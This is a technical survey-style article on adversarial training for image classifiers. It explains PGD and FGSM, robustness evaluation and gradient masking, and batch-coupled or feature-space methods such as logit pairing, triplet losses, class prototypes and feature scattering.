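# Adversarial training that uses the whole batch or the feature space

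## Adversarial training one example at a time

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify inputs correctly even after someone has altered them slightly to cause a mistake. While the network trains, an algorithm searches for small harmful changes to the training data, and the network learns from the changed data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and most versions of the method treat each training image separately, with one search and one penalty per image. Since 2018, a smaller group of methods has instead based the search or the penalty on relations among the images in a batch (the group of examples, often 128, that the network processes before each update of its weights) or on the network's internal features. These methods modify the per-image version but keep most of its procedure.

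### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to an ordinary one but that the classifier classifies incorrectly. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), caps that change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255.

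Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to networks behaving in a largely linear way. A purely linear score is the sum of each input times its weight. The most harmful change within the budget moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). With ε = 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.01, the score moves by about 0.96, although each input moves by only about three per cent of its range. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its contributions mostly cancel.

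### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image and y is its correct label. The loss L is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The perturbation δ can be anything in the allowed set S, which lets every pixel change by up to ε. E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

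If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no allowed change to that image can fool the network. But nobody computes that maximum exactly for a large network. An attack finds a δ that gives a high loss, and training treats this δ as if it were the worst. Its loss is only a lower bound on the maximum. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the gradient with respect to the weights at a true maximiser, but Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that its conditions fail for real networks. They based their case for the procedure on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

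### One signed step, and many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest attack in common use. It runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel brightens. It then discards the size of each entry, keeps the sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

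x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget. After every step it projects the image back into the allowed region, which under a per-pixel budget simply means clipping each pixel. Here is one such step for three pixels, on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2:

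| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean value | 100 | 37 | 252 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 29 to 45 | 244 to 255 |
| Random start | 107 | 34 | 254 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.004 | −0.9 | +0.02 |
| After the signed step | 109 | 32 | 256 |
| After clipping | 108 | 32 | 255 |

The budget limits the change to pixel A, and the maximum pixel value of 255 limits the change to pixel C. Pixel B has a gradient 225 times as large as A's but still moves by the same two levels. With the same signs, FGSM from the clean image would give 108, 29 and 255 in one step.

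For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Each weight update therefore takes eight forward and backward passes, seven for the attack and one for the update itself, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training. Single-step attacks still attract interest because they need less computation, although training on them can produce a network that resists FGSM but not PGD.

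The evidence that PGD is worth the computation came from restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

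### Why the attack on one image ignores the others

For a batch of n images the standard loss is an average of n terms:

(1/n) · [ max over δ1 of L(θ, x1 + δ1, y1) + … + max over δn of L(θ, xn + δn, yn) ]

Each perturbation appears in exactly one term and has its own budget, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising every term alone. Replace the other 127 images in the batch and the best attack on the first one stays as it was. The images do meet in the weight update, where their gradients add up, but adding is all that happens to them. This is a per-sample loss: a sum of terms, each depending on one example. (One implementation detail muddies this. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations by the batch's own mean and variance, lets images influence one another slightly in training mode. It is a property of the network and would be there under any loss.)

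Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, objected that this treatment neglects the relations between samples. They described their own method as equivalent to adding to the ordinary loss a regulariser, that is, an extra penalty, of the form

R(x1, ..., xn) ≠ R′(x1) + … + R′(xn)

An objective is batch-coupled when the inequality holds, meaning that it cannot be written as a sum of functions of single inputs, even with a different function for each input.

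When an objective couples two images, the attack on one can depend on the other. Suppose a network reduces each of two images to one number, a for the first and b for the second. The penalty a² + b² splits into one term per image, but (a − b)² doesn't, because expanding it gives the cross term −2ab. The slope of (a − b)² with respect to a is 2(a − b). With a = 1 and b = 3, the slope is −4, so an attacker who wants a larger penalty pushes a down. If the second image is replaced by one with b = 0, the slope becomes +2 and the attacker pushes a up. The perturbation of the first image reverses even though only the second image changed. In general, a smooth objective is coupled if the gradient for one input changes when another input changes.

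Zhang and Wang pointed out that their method reduces to standard adversarial training if the coupled distance is replaced with a sum of ordinary per-image losses. The per-sample objective is therefore a special case, and experiments are needed to determine whether the extra generality improves robustness.

### Three separate choices

Papers in this area often change several parts of the training recipe at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a gain. The attack objective is the quantity that the perturbation is meant to increase, and the training loss is the quantity that the weight update decreases. They are the same function in the min-max formula, but they can differ. Zhang and Wang choose perturbations by a distance between two whole batches, then update the weights with plain cross-entropy on the perturbed images. Adversarial logit pairing instead keeps an ordinary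 per-image attack and adds a penalty to the training loss for the gap between the logits (the class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities) of a clean image and its perturbed copy. That penalty compares two network outputs but still splits into one term per training example, so pairing alone does not make a loss batch-coupled.

An attack can use hidden features to decide how to change the pixels, or it can change the hidden features directly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried changing the hidden features in 2014. In networks whose hidden activations have no upper limit, training made the activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. They concluded that perturbing the input usually worked better for such networks. Pixel perturbations avoid this problem because the network cannot rescale the image it receives.

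### How to measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. It can only overstate the network's true robustness at that budget, because a stronger attack may find a harmful perturbation that a weaker one missed.

In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through them. A black-box adversary has only partial information, and may query the network or build perturbations on a substitute network and hope they transfer. White-box attacks should therefore do more damage, and they did on Mądry and colleagues' network. It correctly classified 50.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images under a seven-step PGD attack with full access, and 64.2% when the same attack was transferred from an independently trained copy.

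When that order is reversed, gradient masking is usually the suspected cause. A defence masks gradients when adversarial examples exist but its gradients don help find them. With cross-entropy, this can happen simply because the logits are large. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 3 in the logits, and all logits are then multiplied by 100. Every decision stays the same, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the lead is now 300, and the gradient contains a factor of about e to the power −300, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Because the sign of zero is zero, an attack that follows the gradient's sign leaves the pixels unchanged, and the evaluator records the image as robust.

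Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every gradient entry was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. Masking can also arise without large logits. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that training on single-step attacks can produce a loss surface so sharply curved near the data that a single gradient gives a poor attack direction.

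Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masking of this general kind. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not. They also listed warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones
- attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images
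- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget brings no more successes

Passing this checklist is weaker evidence than failing it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs miss some cases of gradient obfuscation and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to remove hand-tuning from evaluation, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

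- APGD on cross-entropy, a PGD variant that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. The basic version divides the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplying all three by 100.
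- FAB, again with nine target classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Of the two fixes to PGD, the new loss lowered robust accuracy more. Averaged over 43 models, robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy, 54.00% with the automatic step size, and 48.53% with both the automatic step size and the untargeted form of the new loss.

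Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, and results from adaptive attacks support that view. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs against a particular defence after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke or substantially weakened all thirteen defences they examined, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already run adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they concluded that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In one of their techniques, which is directly relevant to feature-based methods, the attacker picks an image from another class and perturbs the victim image until the two have matching features at some inner layer. Even if the training objective couples the images in a batch, the trained network classifies each image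 separately, so the attacker can work on one image at a time.

### TRADES, the usual comparison

Papers on newer methods usually compare them with plain PGD training and with TRADES. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives TRADES by splitting the robust error into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that lie too close to the decision boundary. The loss correspondingly adds cross-entropy on the clean image to 1/λ times the largest divergence the attack can find between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images. The attack needs no label. It starts from a tiny random displacement, because the divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, and takes ten PGD steps in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Both the loss and the attack treat each image separately. Raising 1/λ increases robustness but lowers clean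 accuracy. With 1/λ = 1, a wide CIFAR-10 network reached 88.64% accuracy on clean images and 49.14% under a 20-step PGD attack; with 1/λ = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. A later evaluation with AutoAttack found 53.08% robust accuracy for the second network.

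## Logit pairing, triplets and class prototypes, 2018 to 2019

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced adversarial logit pairing in a paper of the same name, the year before TRADES appeared. They worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, on which earlier defences had error rates of about 99% under strong multi-step attacks.

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to label a perturbed cat as a cat. It gives no signal that the perturbed picture belongs with one particular clean picture. Adversarial logit pairing supplies that signal by minimising

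J + λ · (1/m) · [ ‖f(x1) − f(x1′)‖² + … + ‖f(xm) − f(xm′)‖² ]

Here J is the adversarial training loss, which Kannan and colleagues computed on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images. The vector f(x) holds the logits for image x, x′ is the perturbed copy of x, m is the number of clean images, and λ is the penalty's weight. Both the penalty and the PGD attack that produces x′ treat each training image separately.

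Clean logit pairing does use relations among samples, in the loss. There is no attack during training. The method adds random noise to the images, divides the batch into halves, and pairs each image in one half with an arbitrary image in the other:

J′ + λ · (2/m) · [ sum over i = 1 to m/2 of ‖f(xi) − f(xj)‖² ], with j = i + m/2

J′ is the ordinary loss on clean images. The paired images usually come from different classes, so making their logits agree seems odd. Kannan and colleagues included the method as a control, to see what pairing did without adversarial examples, and were surprised when it scored well.

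A network can reduce the clean logit pairing penalty simply by making its logits less extreme, because the squared gap between two images' logits, averaged over random pairs, is twice the total variance of the logits. Suppose a two-class network gives a cat the logits (4, 0) and a dog the logits (0, 4). The squared gap is 16 + 16 = 32. Halving every logit reduces the gap to 8, and both answers are still correct. Kannan and colleagues suspected something similar and tried "logit squeezing", which penalises the size of each image's logits and needs no pairs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, squeezing did slightly better than pairing. Clean logit pairing is batch-coupled, since each squared gap contains a cross term between two images, but the coupling was probably not the source of its scores.

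For the ImageNet experiment, Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network on 53 graphics cards for about six days. All the attacks were targeted, meaning each was designed to produce one chosen wrong class. The budget was at most 16/255, the step size at most 2/255, and the number of steps at most ten. Under the most damaging attack they used, the network with adversarial logit pairing classified 27.9% of the images correctly. PGD training on the same kind of mixed batches gave 3.9%, and the best earlier result was 1.5%.

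The gains on easier data were much smaller, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The variants without an attack came fairly close to PGD training, with 86.4% on MNIST for squeezing and 39.1% on SVHN for clean pairing. They were attractive because they needed less computation, and clean pairing adds almost none to ordinary training.

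### Longer attacks on logit pairing

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the budget of 16/255 but ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps towards randomly chosen target classes. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network output the target class 98.6% of the time. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. Even in the original evaluation code, raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy.

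Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface lower and bumpier close to the image, so short attacks stopped too early, but attacks with more steps still succeeded.

They also objected to two parts of the training objective. It includes the loss on clean images, which the min-max formula does not, and it uses targeted attacks. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. A network trained this way may therefore resist a push towards a random class and still confuse two similar breeds of dog.

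In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the re-evaluation's result but said that different, unreleased networks had produced their published numbers. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, added that the network Engstrom and colleagues tested was trained with a classification loss on clean images only, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with mixed-batch adversarial training.

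Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained their own networks, including the combination that Kannan and colleagues recommended. They searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then restarted PGD from many random points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. On MNIST, clean logit pairing scored 62.4% under the default attack of 40 small steps from one starting point, but 4.1% under an attack with 200 large steps and 10,000 restarts. Logit squeezing fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255 (twice the usual one), clean pairing fell to 0.0% and squeezing to 1.7%. For some MNIST images, PGD found an adversarial example only from a good starting point, which explains why a single run missed so many.

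Adversarial logit pairing held up better. The table gives robust accuracy under their strongest attack, with and without pairing, for networks trained on mixed batches and networks trained only on adversarial images. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, and the attacks on it were targeted.

| | Mixed batches | Mixed, with pairing | Adversarial only | Adversarial only, with pairing |
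| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing added 1.7 to 4.1 points to mixed-batch training, much less than the original jump from 3.9% to 27.9%. When all the training images were adversarial, it made almost no difference on two data sets and lost 2.3 points on MNIST. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so a gap of 0.3 points is three images. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the remaining gains were real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

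### Triplets

Logit pairing only pulls outputs together, and clean pairing does so even for images of different classes. Metric learning, an older technique, trains a network so that distances between feature vectors reflect whether the inputs belong together. One common form uses triplets, each consisting of an anchor, a positive from the anchor's class, and a negative from another class. The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least a set margin.

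Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, turned to triplets after examining what PGD does to a network's features. In ordinary and adversarially trained networks alike, the attack moved an image's features away from its own class and in among the real images of the wrong class. Their remedy was to make the perturbed image the anchor:

max( 0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + α )

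D is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and α is the margin, set to 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The features come from the penultimate layer, from which the network computes its logits. The positive is another clean image, chosen at random from the anchor's true class.

The choice of negative matters more, because most images from other classes already lie far enough from the anchor to satisfy the margin and so contribute no gradient. Mao and colleagues therefore drew a pool of clean images (500 on CIFAR-10, where the training batch held only 50) and used the wrong-class image nearest to the anchor as the negative. They did not search the whole training set, partly because of the computation required and partly because extremely close negatives can slow training.

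Here is an example with two-dimensional features. The anchor is a perturbed cat at (4, 3), and the positive is a clean cat at (5, 0). The cosine between them is 0.8, so their distance is 0.2. The pool contains two possible negatives:

| Candidate negative | Features | Cosine with anchor | Distance from anchor | Triplet loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.2 − 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.19 |
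| Truck | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 − 0.40 + 0.03 < 0, so 0 |

The network would learn nothing from the truck here. The dog is nearer to the anchor, so the method selects it, and the gradient of the 0.19 loss turns the anchor towards the cat and away from the dog. If training moved the anchor to (12, 5) and left the other vectors in place, the anchor would be about 0.08 from the cat and 0.14 from the dog. The gap of 0.06 exceeds the margin, so the loss would be zero.

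On CIFAR-10, the training loss was the cross-entropy on the perturbed image, plus twice the triplet loss, plus a small penalty on the length of the feature vectors. The attack was ordinary PGD on cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues left the triplet term out of the attack because including it would have been inefficient, so the attack, unlike the training loss, does not depend on relations among samples.

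They tested the CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD, restarted 20 times, at the usual budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 45.21% with plain adversarial training, 45.98% with adversarial logit pairing, and 50.03% with triplet training. On clean images, triplet training reached 86.21%, about a point below plain adversarial training. A version with random negatives reached 45.55% under attack and 81.02% on clean images. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the relations themselves helped, because the two triplet versions differed only in how they chose the negative.

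The random-negative network had scored 49.94% from a single starting point. Restarts lowered that by more than four points, compared with half a point for plain adversarial training.

The best pool size is less certain. Mao and colleagues found that robustness peaked with pools of 500 to 1,000 images, but under 20-step PGD with one start, their scores for pools between 250 and 2,000 varied only from 50.20% to 51.22%. Under the same attack, their main network scored 51.59% with a pool of 500, while the network in the pool-size experiment scored 50.46% with the same stated pool size. These two networks differed by at least as much as the networks with different pool sizes did. Pool size had a clearer effect on training time. An update took 1.8 seconds with a random negative, 2.7 with a pool of 500 and 6.0 with a pool of 2,000.

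Croce and Hein later tested both networks with AutoAttack and measured robust accuracy of 47.41% for Mao and colleagues' triplet-trained network and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which used plain adversarial training. The triplet network's lead shrank from 4.8 points to 3.4, although this compares only one network of each kind.

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) combined triplets with adversarial training a few months before Mao and colleagues did. It also used the perturbed image as the anchor. The positive was the clean original of that image, and for data with more than two classes, the negative came from the class that the network had mistaken the anchor for. Distance was the largest difference in any coordinate at the last fully connected layer. As in Mao and colleagues' method, the loss used other samples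 from the batch, but the attacks did not.

The evidence for this version is weaker. Li and colleagues trained networks on gradient-based attacks such as FGSM, and these networks had almost no robustness against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. Results were best when the training and test attacks matched. Li and colleagues also added their triplet term to defences that, by their own account, relied on obfuscated gradients. For one of these defences, the CIFAR-10 error rate under an iterative attack fell from 20.9% to 13.4%, but this may only mean that the attack was unsuitable for such a defence.

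*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) kept the basic loss and also applied it to invariance attacks, which change what an image shows without changing the network's answer. It used the clean image as the anchor and the perturbed one as the positive, an order that had scored about a point lower in Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

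### Class prototypes

A triplet compares an image with individual members of other classes. A cheaper option is to keep one vector per class, a prototype or class centre, and compare every image with those. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, built their prototype conformity loss this way. For an image with features f and correct class y, out of k classes, the loss is

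‖f − c(y)‖ − (1/(k − 1)) · [ sum over the other classes j of ( ‖f − c(j)‖ + ‖c(y) − c(j)‖ ) ]

where c(j) is the centre of class j. Minimising the first distance draws the features towards their own centre. The subtracted distances push the features away from the other centres and push the centres apart. The centres are trainable parameters, which the network learns along with its weights.

Mustafa and colleagues added this loss to cross-entropy after each of the last two convolutional stages of a ResNet-110 network and at the 1,024-unit layer just before the logits. Without adversarial training, a network with the loss only at the last of these layers had 13.56% accuracy under PGD, and one with the loss at all three had 27.23%.

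This is a per-sample loss. Once the class centres are fixed, each image has its own term, and changing one image does not affect the gradient for another. Other images matter only because they moved the centres, along with the rest of the weights, in earlier updates. When Mustafa and colleagues combined the method with adversarial training, their training attack followed the gradient of the whole loss, including the prototype term. Both the attack and the loss therefore used an image's relation to the class centres, but not relations among the samples in a batch.

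Mustafa and colleagues gave a geometric argument for robustness. An attacker with a given budget can move an image's features only to a certain set of points. If the sets for images of different classes never overlap, no allowed perturbation can turn one class into another. But the argument requires a limit on how far a perturbation moves the features, and the loss on clean images doesn't impose one. Suppose two classes have centres at 0 and 10 on a line, and an image of the first class is at 2. Its loss is 2 − (8 + 10) = −16. If all features and centres are multiplied by ten, the loss drops to −160. Every possible image still has the same nearest centre, because each perturbation now moves the features ten times as far, so the loss can keep falling without any gain in robustness. Adversarial training helps somewhat, since it applies the loss to perturbed images too.

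Mustafa and colleagues reported high accuracies for 2019. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255), their network had 27.2% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training and 46.7% with it, alongside 91.9% on clean images. At a smaller budget of 0.02, they reported 58.5%, compared with 48.5% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

Their PGD attack was short, though, with ten steps of one tenth of the budget from a random starting point. No pixel could move by more than one full budget, so a pixel that started on one side of its original value could not reach the opposite end of its allowed range. FGSM left the adversarially trained network with 74.9% accuracy, 28 points more than PGD did, whereas the gap in Mądry and colleagues' network had been about ten points. A large gap suggests a strongly curved loss surface, on which a longer or better-designed attack may lower accuracy much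 further.

Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking. As expected without masking, iterative attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They also attacked the combined loss with access to the learned centres, which lowered accuracy only from 46.7% to 44.75%. None of these tests revealed how weak the defence was. Croce and Hein later reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with this loss to below 1%.

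Researchers have continued to work with prototypes. In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier defences of this kind let adversarial examples shift the prototypes and kept separate vectors for prototypes and classifier weights, which could make the prototypes unstable. Their method uses one vector per class as both prototype and classifier weights, and updates it only on clean images. It also fixes the length of each vector, so the prototypes cannot move apart just by growing longer. They claimed higher clean accuracy than other leading methods. In the introduction they also claimed greater robustness than rival methods, but in the abstract they described the robustness as competitive.

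## Feature scattering, 2019

Feature scattering, which Zhang and Wang published in 2019, perturbs a whole batch of images together but trains with ordinary cross-entropy, which has one term per image. Triplet training, from the same year, attacks each image separately and compares images with one another in the loss. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.9% for a network they had trained with Mądry and colleagues' method.

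### The case against label-guided attacks

FGSM and PGD use the correct label to choose the perturbation, so a network trained on many such perturbations may learn to infer the label from the perturbation and rely less on the picture. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called this label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an ImageNet network on batches that were half clean images and half FGSM images. Its accuracy rose from 76.6% on clean test images to 88.7% on the same images after an FGSM attack limited to eight brightness levels per pixel.

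The effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label. With a single step towards the class the network gave the lowest probability, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on perturbed ones. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues thought this was probably because the network cannot easily predict the result of many steps.

Zhang and Wang found both remedies unsatisfactory because extra attack steps lengthen training proportionally and, in their view, aiming at a wrong class does not completely remove the leak. They wanted an attack that uses no labels.

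If iterative attacks don't leak labels, then label leaking cannot explain why seven-step PGD training scored so much lower than feature scattering. Leaving the labels out of an attack also doesn't guarantee that it won't leak them. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking after single-step training even when the attack did not use the true labels. This is plausible because a trained network's outputs reveal the class of most training images, and any attack computed from those outputs can pass that information on.

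Zhang and Wang also objected to the direction in which ordinary attacks move images. Natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Training on clean images determines where the decision boundary crosses this surface but constrains the boundary much less elsewhere. An attack that uses labels pushes each image towards the boundary. They argued that this tilts the data where the boundary is close to the surface, and in effect shrinks the surface where the boundary is farther away, by pulling the data towards it. Adversarial examples for different images also tend to crowd together in one large region. The network then trains on data that differ from real images and cover few directions.

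They supported this argument with an illustration and earlier research, but did not prove it. One objection is that an attacker at test time does aim at the boundary, so a training attack that ignores it may be more varied but resembles the real threat less.

They also argue that attacking each image separately wastes information. The positions of neighbouring images reflect the shape of the data, and both attacks and defences could use that.

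### A distance between two batches

Feature scattering searches for a perturbed batch that, as a set, is as far as possible from the clean batch. The "features" are the logits. Zhang and Wang described the feature extractor as the network up to the softmax, and their released training code, *attack_methods.py*, also compares logits.

Comparing two sets of points requires some rule for which point goes with which. The Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, two standard measures of the difference between distributions, are no help here, because they give no useful gradient when the two sets have no points in common. The optimal transport distance does. Imagine that every clean image holds an equal share of some material, and that the perturbed images must receive equal shares. Moving material from clean image i to perturbed image j costs

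C(i, j) = 1 − cosine of the angle between f(xi) and f(xj′)

per unit, where f(x) is the vector of logits. The cost is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. If T(i, j) is the amount moved from i to j, the distance between the batches is

D = min over T of [ sum over all i and j of T(i, j) · C(i, j) ]

For a batch of n images, each row and column of T must sum to 1/n. *Spectral analysis of matrix scaling and operator scaling* (2019) describes this kind of problem as a generalisation of minimum-weight perfect matching. When all the row and column sums are equal, as they are here, some one-to-one matching always achieves the minimum.

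An exact solution takes time. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, noted that general solvers need time proportional to at least d³ log d for two distributions over d points. He proposed an approximation that rewards plans for spreading the material around, measured by the entropy of T. The best plan then has a simple form, which Sinkhorn's algorithm finds as follows:

1. Replace every cost C(i, j) with exp(−C(i, j)/β), where β controls how strongly the method favours spreading.
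2. Rescale each row so that it has the required sum.
3. Rescale each column so that it has the required sum. This usually spoils the row sums, so go back to step 2, and stop when both are right.

As *Greedy stochastic algorithms for entropy-regularized optimal transport problems* (2018) points out, the operation that takes the most computation is multiplying a matrix by a vector, which graphics cards do well in parallel. The answer is only approximate. On MNIST digits, Cuturi found distances about 10% above the exact ones even with little spreading. Zhang and Wang set β to 0.01.

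### Two images that change places

Take two clean images, A and B, with logits (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose a perturbation moves A's logits to (0.6, 0.8) and B's to (0.8, 0.6). All these vectors have length 1, so each cosine is just the sum of the products of their coordinates. For clean A and its own copy it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which gives a cost of 0.4. The costs are:

| | Perturbed A, (0.6, 0.8) | Perturbed B, (0.8, 0.6) |
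| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean A, (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Clean B, (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average distance is 0.4 if each image is matched to its own copy, but only 0.2 if A is matched to B's copy and B to A's. Optimal transport uses the  matching with the smallest average distance, so D is 0.2. Both images have moved far, but they have nearly swapped places, so the set as a whole has changed little and the attack gains little.

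It would increase D more by moving the two apart. If the perturbed logits were (0.6, −0.8) for A and (−0.8, 0.6) for B, the cost of matching each to its own original would still be 0.4, but the cost of matching it to the other original would be 1.8. Exchanging them would no longer lower the cost, and D would be 0.4.

But these vectors are logits, so the larger entry decides the class. The network misclassifies both images when A and B change places, but still classifies both correctly when they move apart, even though the transport distance is then twice as large. Two images in two classes are an extreme case, but they show that a larger transport distance need not mean a more harmful perturbation.

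For the exchanged pair, Sinkhorn's algorithm with β = 0.01 turns the costs of 0.2 and 0.4 into e⁻²⁰ and e⁻⁴⁰. Their ratio is about 485 million to one, so almost all the material follows the lower-cost route. With β = 0.2 the ratio would be only 2.7 to one, so about 73% of the material would take the lower-cost route and 27% the other, for a total cost of 0.25.

Complete exchanges between classes are probably rare in practice, because Zhang and Wang's attack computes the matching once, when every copy is still close to its original. But images of the same class may have logits that point in almost the same direction. Where their costs differ by much less than 0.01, the algorithm spreads each image's share over several copies, so the attack pushes a copy away from a blend of similar images and not only from its own original.

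### One training update

For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Compute the logits of the clean images.
2. Add random noise to every pixel, drawn evenly from −ε to +ε.
3. Compute the logits of the noisy images and the cosine cost of every pair.
4. Find the matching T.
5. Compute the gradient of the total cost with respect to the noisy pixels. Move each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip it to the budget and to the valid pixel range.
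6. Update the weights with cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

The pseudocode does not specify whether T stays fixed during the gradient computation in step 5. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, correctly assumed that it does. The gradient for a perturbed image therefore depends directly only on the clean images matched to it, although the matching depends on the whole batch. In *attack_methods.py*, the attack uses a copy of the network in evaluation mode, where batch normalisation uses stored averages, so the images influence one another only through the matching.

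Unlike FGSM, the attack changes some pixels by less than the full budget. With a budget of 8, if the noise lowers a pixel from 100 to 95 and the gradient is positive, the step raises it to 103, a net change of 3.

The noise is necessary. Without it, each perturbed image would equal its original, so the optimal plan would match every image to itself and D would be zero. Because zero is the minimum of D, the gradient would also be zero, and a step along its sign would leave the images unchanged. TRADES needs a small random displacement for the same reason.

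Zhang and Wang wrote the whole procedure as

min over θ of (1/n) · [ L(θ, x1′, y1) + … + L(θ, xn′, yn) ], where x1′, …, xn′ maximise D

This is a bilevel problem and not a min-max one, because the inner optimisation has its own objective, D, which contains no labels.

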